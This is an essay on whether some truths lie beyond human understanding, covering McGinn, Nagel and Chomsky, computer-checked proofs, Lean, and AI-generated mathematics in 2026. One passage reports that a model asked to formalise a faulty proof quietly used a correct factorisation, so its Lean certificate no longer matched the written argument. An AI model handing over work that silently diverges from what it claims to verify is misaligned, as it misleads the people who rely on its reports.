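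Deutsch conceded to Patel that people could not solve many travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. In practice, the problem is often easier than the formula suggests, because clever methods can rule out most routes without checking each one, and a route that is 1% too long is usually good enough. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies this kind of limit to explanation by comparing people to simple machines that cannot do what more complex ones can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory, for example, cannot check whether the brackets match in every text, because some texts have more open brackets than it can track. The paper argues that people will fail to comprehend some explanations from superintelligent systems, even if they could comprehend them given infinite time.

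The comparison confuses computing with understanding, which is the same mistake as saying that the child understands addition. A long computation can have a short explanation. Checking a trillion brackets would take a person thousands of years, but she can learn in a minute what it means for brackets to match. Likewise, anyone who has followed the calculation about the salesman's routes understands why the search takes so long, even though they couldn't finish it. The objection succeeds only where the explanation itself is too long to learn and nobody can shorten it, which may be true of some mathematical proofs.

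Deutsch argues that if a lifetime is too short for a task, people can live longer or hand the task down through the generations. Handing it down works well for computing, because each generation can continue from the last line the previous one wrote. It works for understanding only if newcomers can catch up. If a theory takes 20 years to learn, someone who starts at 20 still has decades to extend it. If it took 100 years, everyone would die before they finished learning it, and their notes would not help much, since the next reader would have to start from the beginning.

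Science has mostly avoided this problem because people keep finding shorter ways to explain what earlier generations worked out. Students now learn in months some of what took Newton decades. Researchers can also divide a subject among themselves, though neither approach is guaranteed to work. In Heidari and Mohseni's view, a group understands a result only if its members grasp the parts and can check the whole.

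### Which version of the claim survives?

If "humans" means people using only their own brains, the claim is false, and Deutsch does not defend it. Much of his apparent dispute with Rees disappears on this reading, because in his article on the limits of understanding Rees says only that some truths may be too complex for "unaided human brains" to grasp fully. They disagree when Rees goes further. According to a summary of one of his lectures, he suggested that some concepts may be beyond human brains "even computer-aided".

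No good argument supports the claim that a person could learn any explanation within a lifetime. Computational universality doesn't limit how long a computation can take, and Deutsch told Carroll that running a program might take longer than a lifetime. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a similar condition in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand a good explanation of a neural network "given enough time and memory".

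The surviving claim is that, if understanding is something a computer can do, a person with unlimited time and memory, and with additions to the brain where necessary, could in principle understand whatever any other physical mind could. Deutsch's stronger claim, that people need only their existing minds and external tools, remains a conjecture. The history of science gives it some support, since people have repeatedly learned to explain things that once seemed impossible to explain. But that history includes only the successes, so a concept that humans could never form would not appear in it.

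## Could some truths be closed to the human mind?

Deutsch told Patel that anyone could call any problem insoluble if they never had to explain why. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn have tried to explain why some problems might be insoluble for humans. They argue that the mind's built-in structure makes some theories easy for people to find and may put others permanently out of reach. If they are right, there may be truths that no human or machine could get people to understand.

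### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He sometimes uses "mystery" more cautiously, to mean only a question that remains as obscure today as when people first asked it. The cautious version is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that a question is beyond human minds, because a question can stay obscure for centuries before somebody answers it.

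Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives ordinary speech as one candidate for a mystery. He credits Descartes with noticing that what people say is endlessly new and suits their circumstances but isn't caused by them. A woman who sees rain might say "I left the washing out", or "typical", or nothing at all. Linguists can describe the grammar of whatever she says but can't explain why she chose to say it.

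Chomsky thinks limits come with abilities. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. In his theory, children learn their first language quickly because they are born with expectations about what a grammar can be. A language that broke those expectations would presumably be much harder for them to learn. A mind with no built-in structure would not have limits of this kind, but it would also learn very little. This is a good reason to expect some limits on what humans can understand, though it doesn't show that any particular question is beyond us.

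Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, uses the term epistemic boundedness for the idea that built-in constraints limit which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. The book is mainly about modules, specialised and largely innate mechanisms that each handle one kind of material. If the whole mind consisted of modules, they might not cover every subject. But Fodor suspects that thinking is not modular, and he treats boundedness as a separate issue. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, argues that even a modular mind need not be closed to the questions that puzzle philosophers.

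Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. This view more directly implies limits on what people can understand, unless Rule and Piantadosi are right that people can already express anything by combining the concepts they have.

### McGinn's definition of closure

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), goes further than Chomsky or Fodor by arguing that there is one particular truth humans cannot grasp. He defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P if and only if M's concept-forming procedures "cannot extend to a grasp of P", and as closed to a theory T if and only if they cannot extend to an understanding of T.

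One kind of mind can therefore be closed to something that another understands easily. Closure is also different from a lack of evidence. Humans can't observe galaxies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could a cleverer species in the same place. Closure doesn't make a property any less real, since electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them.

McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. He calls it Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that human minds worked this way. Suppose creatures with Humean minds heat a sealed container of gas, notice that the pressure rises with the temperature, and wonder why. The pressure rises because the gas's molecules hit the walls harder and more often when the gas is hotter. The creatures can't perceive molecules, so they can't form the concept of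 one and will never understand why the pressure rises. McGinn believes people are in the same position with consciousness.

### The link between brain and experience

McGinn takes it for granted that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces conscious experience. He thinks the alternative is a miracle. He then considers how people might form a concept of P.

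A man with toothache can tell by introspection, which means attending to his own experience, that it throbs. However carefully he attends to the throbbing, he won't discover how it depends on his neurons, or even that he has neurons. Analysing the concept of pain won't help either, just as nobody could have discovered how living things arise from chemicals by analysing the concept of life.

They might study the brain instead. A surgeon can see its shape and colour, and a microscope shows its cells, but nobody can see a toothache by looking at a brain. McGinn asks readers to imagine any visible feature of a brain that would explain why it is conscious, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks they will fail because the senses present objects in space, and spatial properties seem to be the wrong kind of thing to explain an experience.

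Scientists can often infer what they can't see, but McGinn argues that they couldn't infer P. They form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Extending the concept of a brain cell only leads to smaller pieces of cell. Even if scientists could invent concepts more freely, they would introduce a new property only when they needed it to explain their data. He thinks physical properties are enough to explain physical events in the brain, so scientists would have no reason to introduce consciousness or P.

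McGinn expects that descendants with much larger brains would be equally stumped if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He even suspects that the theory explaining consciousness is fairly simple. Consciousness seems to have evolved long before language, so it may be easier to produce, even though people understand language far better. This limit is therefore very different from the one posed by a theory that would take 100 years to learn.

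The argument is weakest where it treats the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers use them together. For instance, they record a volunteer's brain activity while he reports whether he can see a faint light. Through his report, their data also include his experience, and the link between that experience and his brain activity needs explaining. McGinn could answer that this produces only correlations, and that any concept scientists used to explain them would still come from one source or the other. But he has shown only that familiar concepts don't connect brain activity and experience, which leaves open the possibility that another concept could.

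He compares consciousness with life to show that consciousness must have a natural explanation, even if people never find it. But the comparison also gives some reason to think they could. Many people once found it inconceivable that ordinary matter could produce living things, and biologists have since explained a great deal of how it does.

### Are humans just another species?

Comparisons like Rees's chimpanzee give a more general reason to expect limits, one that doesn't depend on consciousness. Every other species has limits on what it can understand, so humans probably do too. McGinn describes minds as biological products that come in different shapes and sizes, like bodies. Human brains evolved to cope with things like food, predators and other people, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that had also equipped them to understand everything else.

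This kind of argument is only as strong as the similarity between humans and other species. Humans write books and no other species does, so a limit shared by all other species may not apply to humans. Writing is also one of the most important differences here, because it lets a physics student learn concepts that other people developed over centuries, while a monkey has to work out much of what it knows for itself. Instruments also extend what people can understand. People can't see ultraviolet light as bees can, but they have built devices that detect it and developed a theory that explains it.

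Language also lets people think about things they don't understand. Someone who has never studied physics can wonder whether quarks are heavy, because she uses "quark" to mean whatever physicists mean by it. One reply to Fodor is that people can acquire concepts without limit by deferring to experts and scientific instruments in this way. This may be true of what people can talk about, but as with the Martian words, they can use a word without understanding it.

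Another difference is that monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons, because they don't know there is anything to explain. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, which is some reason to hope they could understand the answer. It isn't a strong reason, because the creatures with the heated gas can also ask a question whose answer they can't understand. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that humans have limits somewhere. Language and tools have clearly moved those limits a long way, and nobody knows how much further they can move them.

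In a 1991 review, Daniel Dennett complained that anyone who defends a claim about the outer limits of human powers should at least look at the concepts that new technology has made available. He thought McGinn had not looked hard enough at how far those limits had already moved. The complaint is fair, since a philosopher in 1850 would have been badly placed to judge what physicists could understand. McGinn's answer, in effect, is that the new concepts don't help, because the microscopic processes that scientists have discovered in the brain seem no closer to consciousness than the brain's overall shape does. But how close something seems to consciousness may depend more on people's intuitions than on the brain.

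### A theory that nobody can picture

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of limit. People are representationally closed to a property if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. Either can occur without the other, as the table shows.

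| | People find their theory intuitive | The true theory defies intuition |
|---|---|---|
| They have a true theory | The heart pumps blood around the body | Quantum mechanics |
| They don't have a true theory | The sun circles the earth | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

(Astronomers eventually corrected their mistake about the sun, so they had never been closed to the truth.)

Quantum mechanics is a good example because physicists can use it in great detail without being able to picture what it describes. Suppose a physicist fires electrons, one at a time, at a barrier with two slits in it. Behind the barrier is a row of detectors. For each slit, the theory assigns a number called an amplitude to the electron's reaching a given detector by that route. The probability of finding the electron there is the square of the amplitude. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but ordinary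 ones are enough here.) If the amplitude for one detector is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right, the electron reaches it 1% of the time when either slit is open alone. When both are open, the physicist adds the amplitudes before squaring:

(0.1 + (−0.1))² = 0.

Opening a second slit therefore stops electrons from reaching that detector. This makes no sense if an electron is a tiny ball that goes through one slit or the other. People sometimes say it goes through both, but it is hard to picture a single particle doing that. Physicists can still calculate what will happen if someone moves the slits, adds a third or covers one. If we judge understanding by performance on new cases, they understand a good deal of quantum mechanics.

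The example isn't perfect, because physicists agree on the equations but still disagree about what they describe. Some would say that physicists have excellent predictions and only a disputed explanation. But the example does show that people can discover a theory and use it well even though it defies their intuitions. Intuitions can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that the ideas of a moving earth and of solid objects made mostly of empty space were once just as hard to accept. They also mention Dennett's suggestion that people can stretch their intuitions with "intuition pumps", thought experiments designed for that purpose.

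This is a serious objection to McGinn's challenge to imagine a feature of the brain that would explain consciousness. If the true theory were as strange as quantum mechanics, people would fail that challenge even if they could discover the theory. The objection is less effective against his argument about inference, which concerns whether people could form the right concept. McGinn had also considered whether people already have the explanation but can't recognise it as one, because they know about brains through the senses and about experience through introspection. He doubted this because people readily accept connections between what they see and what they touch.

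Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn hasn't shown that the human mind is closed to some truths, though they don't claim to have shown that it is open to all of them. They add that he may have misdescribed the problem, as someone would by asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body. No scientist will ever explain that, because it doesn't happen.

### What a bat knows about being a bat

Some experiences may be closed to people even when they understand the relevant theories. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) suggests that an animal is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that animal. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and listening to the echoes. If an echo from a moth returns after 10 milliseconds, the moth is about 1.7 metres away, because sound travels about 3.4 metres in that time, there and back. An explainer could teach a student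 all of this, along with everything that happens in the bat's brain. The student might then be able to predict which moth a bat would chase and when it would turn. But she still wouldn't know what the echoes are like for the bat, or whether the experience resembles seeing, hearing or anything else she has felt.

Imagination doesn't help her much more. She can imagine having webbed arms, eating insects and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but as Nagel points out, she learns only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat.

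Nagel thinks experience, unlike everything else that science explains, can't be explained without accounting for how it seems to whoever has it. A Martian who had never seen anything could still learn what lightning is, because lightning is an electrical discharge as well as a flash. The Martian would miss nothing essential by ignoring how it looks to humans. But if scientists ignore how echoes seem to a bat, they leave out what they were trying to explain.

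Thomas Nagel concludes that there are facts people can't state or comprehend. He asks anyone who doubts this to imagine Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. If the Martians failed and decided that it wasn't like anything in particular, people would know they were wrong.

Some philosophers accept the example but deny that the student is missing a fact. David Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as imagining, remembering and recognising it. On his view, she knows every truth about bats and lacks only a skill, much as someone can know everything about bicycles and be unable to ride one. If Lewis is right, the bat is an example of an ability that no explanation can provide, rather than a truth that is closed to humans.

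The gap is also a matter of degree. Nagel mentions that blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's more refined version. He also proposes developing an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that could describe the structure of an experience to someone who cannot have it, though he expects that something would always be left out. A person blind from birth would learn little from being told that red is like the sound of a trumpet. She might learn more from being told that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that nothing looks both red and green all over.

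McGinn uses the bat to support his own argument. He argues that a complete theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience would have to refer to that experience, so nobody could understand the theory without a concept of what the experience is like. People can't form that concept, so even if they could explain their own consciousness, they couldn't explain a bat's. He doesn't think an objective phenomenology would show how the felt part of the experience depends on the brain.

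### What could a better teacher do?

Whether a cleverer explainer could help depends on why people don't understand. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) points out that a missing concept is only one of several things that can stop a mind from considering a hypothesis. The mind may also be limited in which hypotheses it would think of, or in what the brain can carry out. One example of a brain limit, which Fodor discusses, is the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat only about seven unrelated items after hearing a list once.

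| Obstacle | Example | What a better explainer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to keep in mind | A list of 20 unrelated items | Divide it up, or let people take notes |
| Nobody thinks of the right idea | A true theory that is too odd to occur to anyone | State the theory |
| The theory defies intuition | An electron and two slits | Provide practice, though it may always feel strange |
| People can't form the concept | Molecules, for a Humean mind | Nothing, as long as the mind stays the same |
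| People can't have the experience | A bat's sonar | Describe its structure, but not what it is like |

People can easily mistake an idea that nobody would think of for a concept that nobody could form. Much of McGinn's argument concerns how people might arrive at P by themselves, through introspection or by inference from what they observe. If it shows only that they would never think of P, a being that already had the theory could teach it to them. To establish closure, he needs to show that even the best teaching would fail, and he says little about teaching.

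McGinn's own remarks suggest where a teacher might start. He allows that a mind might solve the problem if it could think about brains and consciousness as people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. People already have mathematical concepts, and physicists used mathematics to reach quantum mechanics when they could no longer picture what they were studying. Perhaps people could also use it to reach P, although McGinn thinks that a mind able to think about consciousness this way would have to be radically unlike a human one.

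He also leaves open whether any possible mind could solve the problem. If none could, even a more intelligent explainer would have no solution to teach.

Practice may be more useful than explanation for understanding an unfamiliar experience. A sighted person who wants some idea of what sonar is like would probably learn more from practising with a blindfold and a cane than from reading another book about bats. Going further might require changing her brain or senses, with something like Deutsch's implants, and it is debatable whether that would still count as teaching.

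People might have good reason to believe a truth they could never understand. Nagel imagines someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and opens it weeks later to find a butterfly. This person has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without any idea how. Similarly, suppose a machine had the correct theory of consciousness and used it to identify which unresponsive patients were aware of their surroundings. Doctors could check its answers against what patients remembered after recovering. If it was nearly always right, they would have good reason to trust it about the next patient, even if nobody could ever understand the theory.

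## What do people gain from a proof too long to follow?

Mathematicians already accept some results whose proofs nobody can follow from beginning to end. Each step in these proofs is easy, but there are too many of them. This differs from the problem of consciousness, which McGinn thought people lacked the concepts to understand. A computer can check the steps and give people an excellent reason to believe the result, even if they never find out why it is true.

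### Two proofs that needed a computer

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never match. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof starts with an argument that people can follow. If any maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would contain at least one of them. A computer then found that, for each arrangement, a smaller one could take its place, and every four-colouring of the new map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The new map would therefore also need five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the smallest.

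Someone who learns this understands the strategy, but not why every arrangement on the list works. In the 1990s, other mathematicians cut the list to 633, which would still be very tedious to check by hand.

A more extreme case concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that it is impossible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

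There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. The researchers' program followed the consequences of each choice. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When a chain of forced choices ends in a contradiction, the program can discard every colouring that starts the same way. It divided the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and then divided those into billions. The search took about two days on 800 processors.

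The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. A terabyte is a trillion characters, so at 1,000 characters a minute a person would need

200,000,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 200,000,000,000 minutes

to read it, or about 380,000 years without a break. That is longer than our species has existed. Heule and colleagues write that such proofs are, to a human, "a giant heap of random information".

They did find part of an explanation. In every successful colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 are both the opposite colour. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 completes a single-coloured triple whether it is red or blue. Anyone can check the two triples with a pocket calculator. Most of the proof shows that those four numbers can't be coloured any other way, and nobody has a short reason for that.

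### Does every fact have a short explanation?

A simple count shows that most information cannot be compressed. Take all the strings of n zeros and ones, of which there are 2ⁿ. A description that saves more than 10 bits can be at most n − 11 bits long, and the number of descriptions that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each description can pick out only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that short. Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than the string itself. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin has argued that, similarly, some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than the facts themselves.

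The count can't be applied to any particular theorem, because it concerns typical strings and mathematicians don't choose theorems at random. A long search also doesn't show that no short explanation exists. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. Trying every arrangement by computer would take a very long time, but a short argument shows that they can't. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

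Chaitin also proved that any fixed set of axioms can establish incompressibility only up to a certain level of complexity. Nearly all long strings exceed that level, but nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string does. If a fact had no short explanation, people might never be able to prove that it had none.

Heule and colleagues compressed their 200-terabyte proof into a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can rebuild it with about 13,000 hours of processor time. The programs that produced the proof are, in principle, a much shorter description still, but reading them would not help a person understand it.

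Even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are extraordinarily long. If a formula could take the length of any theorem and calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could find out whether a statement was provable by trying every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for ordinary arithmetic, so there can't be such a formula. But the length of the shortest proof depends on the axioms, and Kurt Gödel pointed out in the same year that stronger axioms can make some proofs dramatically shorter. No one yet knows whether the triples theorem has a proof that people could read.

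### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most recent AI mathematics uses one called Lean. Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, she would write the numbers as 2j and 2k and note that their sum is 2(j + k). In Lean, she also has to define "even", state the theorem using that definition, and justify each rearrangement with a rule of algebra, though automated tools can fill in many of the details. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against a short list of logical rules. If she wrote 2(j − k) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

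A person who relies on the result must still trust that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, because Lean will also certify a proof of the wrong theorem. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the whole numbers from zero upwards, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a reader expects. She should also check that the code contains no additional axioms and no "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved.

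Finally, she must trust the checker. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. For the Pythagorean triples proof, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of all the million cases by a program that had itself been formally proved correct. Even then, the theorem depended on the original problem having been put into logical form correctly. Heule and his colleagues used a 19-line program for this, short enough for a person to read.

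A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw the certificate beside the original text would have had good reason to believe the theorem and no good reason to believe the explanation.

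Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved it can, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires information about four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the closest Lean version of that estimate requires five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper may therefore be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

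### Being convinced without learning why

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red, or what red looks like.

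In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier by answering questions the prover can't predict. Shafi Goldwasser, who later helped develop the theory of whale translation, introduced the idea in 1985 with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. They also defined zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

Colouring a map provides a mathematical example. Some maps need only three colours, and a prover claims to have found such a colouring for a map with 100 borders. Before each round, he swaps the colours around at random and covers every country. The verifier chooses two neighbouring countries, and he uncovers them to show that they differ. If he doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one border is wrong, so she has at least a 1% chance of catching him in each round. The chance that he survives 1,000 rounds is at most

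0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. She learns nothing about the colouring itself, since each round shows her two random different colours, which she could have made up.

The same method works for theorems. A computer can convert the claim "this theorem has a formal proof of under a million lines" into a colouring problem on an enormous map. In 1986, Manuel Blum described how someone could use a similar method to show that they had a proof without revealing it. A machine could therefore convince every mathematician that a famous conjecture was true without helping them understand why.

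Interactive proofs can also settle questions whose ordinary proofs would be far too long to write down. Building on work by several colleagues, Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a verifier with a modest computer could confirm who would win a large game of Hex with perfect play, if a far more powerful prover answered her questions. Researchers have since used the idea to train language models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. But these methods require a precisely stated claim, so they wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know why a damaged valve changes an ECG.

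### The manuscripts OpenAI released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Another claims a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

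About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third at the announcement. For the other results, readers have only the model's written argument. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts.

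Outside mathematicians have given mixed verdicts on the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant and found a Lean proof for just one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in those without a certificate. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

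Readers have often struggled to learn anything from the AI-generated mathematical texts that OpenAI published. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The quality varies, though. Hector Pasten, who works in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

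On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no prose version. If a line averages 40 characters, someone could read all of it in about four years of eight-hour days, but they would be very unlikely to understand the argument by the end.

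Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are nearly always wrong. This time, the Lean community reached a verdict in a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates their checks to four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The checkers were satisfied on all four. Alpöge later said that a widely repeated claim that a written version would take 250,000 pages was a joke.

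The table compares these results with a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, which OpenAI announced in late October.

| Result in 2026 | Written proof | Lean proof | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Published | Published | The two proofs differ |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Published | For about 42% of main results | Errors in some, and many still unchecked |
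| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 1,147 pages, withheld | None published | Five physicists are reviewing it privately |
| Riemann hypothesis | None | 17 million lines | Several independent checkers accept it |

### When only a community understands

People were producing proofs too long for any one reader well before AI. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are for whole numbers. Around a hundred mathematicians spent decades classifying them all, and their proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it.

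By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, the community could still count as understanding the proof if its specialists could grasp and check it between them. But people can easily overestimate what a community knows. Leading specialists declared the classification complete in the early 1980s, but one large case turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. A community can also lose its understanding of a theorem if its specialists retire and nobody replaces them, even if nobody finds a mistake in it.

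In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the whole classification. In the process, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians can now be much more confident that the theorem will outlast the people who proved it, but a young mathematician who wants to know why it is true will still need a good teacher or a lot of time.

Proof assistants also let people divide up new work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately, and reassemble them with confidence that each is correct. Contributors can rely on one another's pieces without understanding them. This helps a group finish a proof, but it also makes it easier to finish one that nobody understands as a whole.

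The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might one day become shared knowledge in the same way. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so different specialists may recognise different parts. But somebody would first have to find those parts in the code. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage" and suspects that much of it is unnecessary.

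### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, mathematicians' job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems was only part of it.

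As a young man, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years, most other researchers had left the subject. He concluded that his papers had given them answers without passing on his way of thinking. He later put more effort into explaining his ideas about three-dimensional spaces, and that field grew. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could easily lead researchers to leave the fields they cover, as Thurston's early papers did.

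The physicist Matthew Schwartz takes nearly the opposite view in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), arguing that people should learn to admire machines that understand what humans can't, as they admire athletes. He describes neural networks that identify top quarks from the particles the quarks decay into, much better than methods based on physicists' knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz expects this gap to grow and thinks the machine's real power lies there.

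Schwartz also rejects the proposal that a machine has understood something only if it can pass its understanding on to a human. He argues that people wouldn't expect a physicist to teach calculus to a cat, so they shouldn't expect a machine to teach them everything. This is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing when they can't follow a proof. His evidence for how far machines will outgrow people is also thin, since he compares the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain.

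His case is strongest in experimental physics, where a better prediction is useful in itself. It is weaker for a theorem that everyone already believed. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they learned little from the certificate that they didn't expect. Many physicists similarly take for granted that Yang–Mills theory exists, because its predictions match their experiments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The 17 million lines of code may contain such advances but don't convey them.

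An unexplained result is more useful when it is surprising. In October, OpenAI also published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve logic puzzles like the one behind the Pythagorean triples must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis. If it is false, researchers who rely on it need to know, even if nobody can explain why.

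Many mathematicians side with Thurston. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that AI companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience also blames the profession for attaching more prestige to proofs than to understanding. Others are delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who called the October release the start of "a new era".

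Some of the companies' results have already led to human work. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its AI-generated disproof, published in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has inspired further developments. It also recruited outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to examine and explain the disproof of that hypothesis. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI will claim no academic credit for its models' discoveries and the experts will get credit for the explanations they write.

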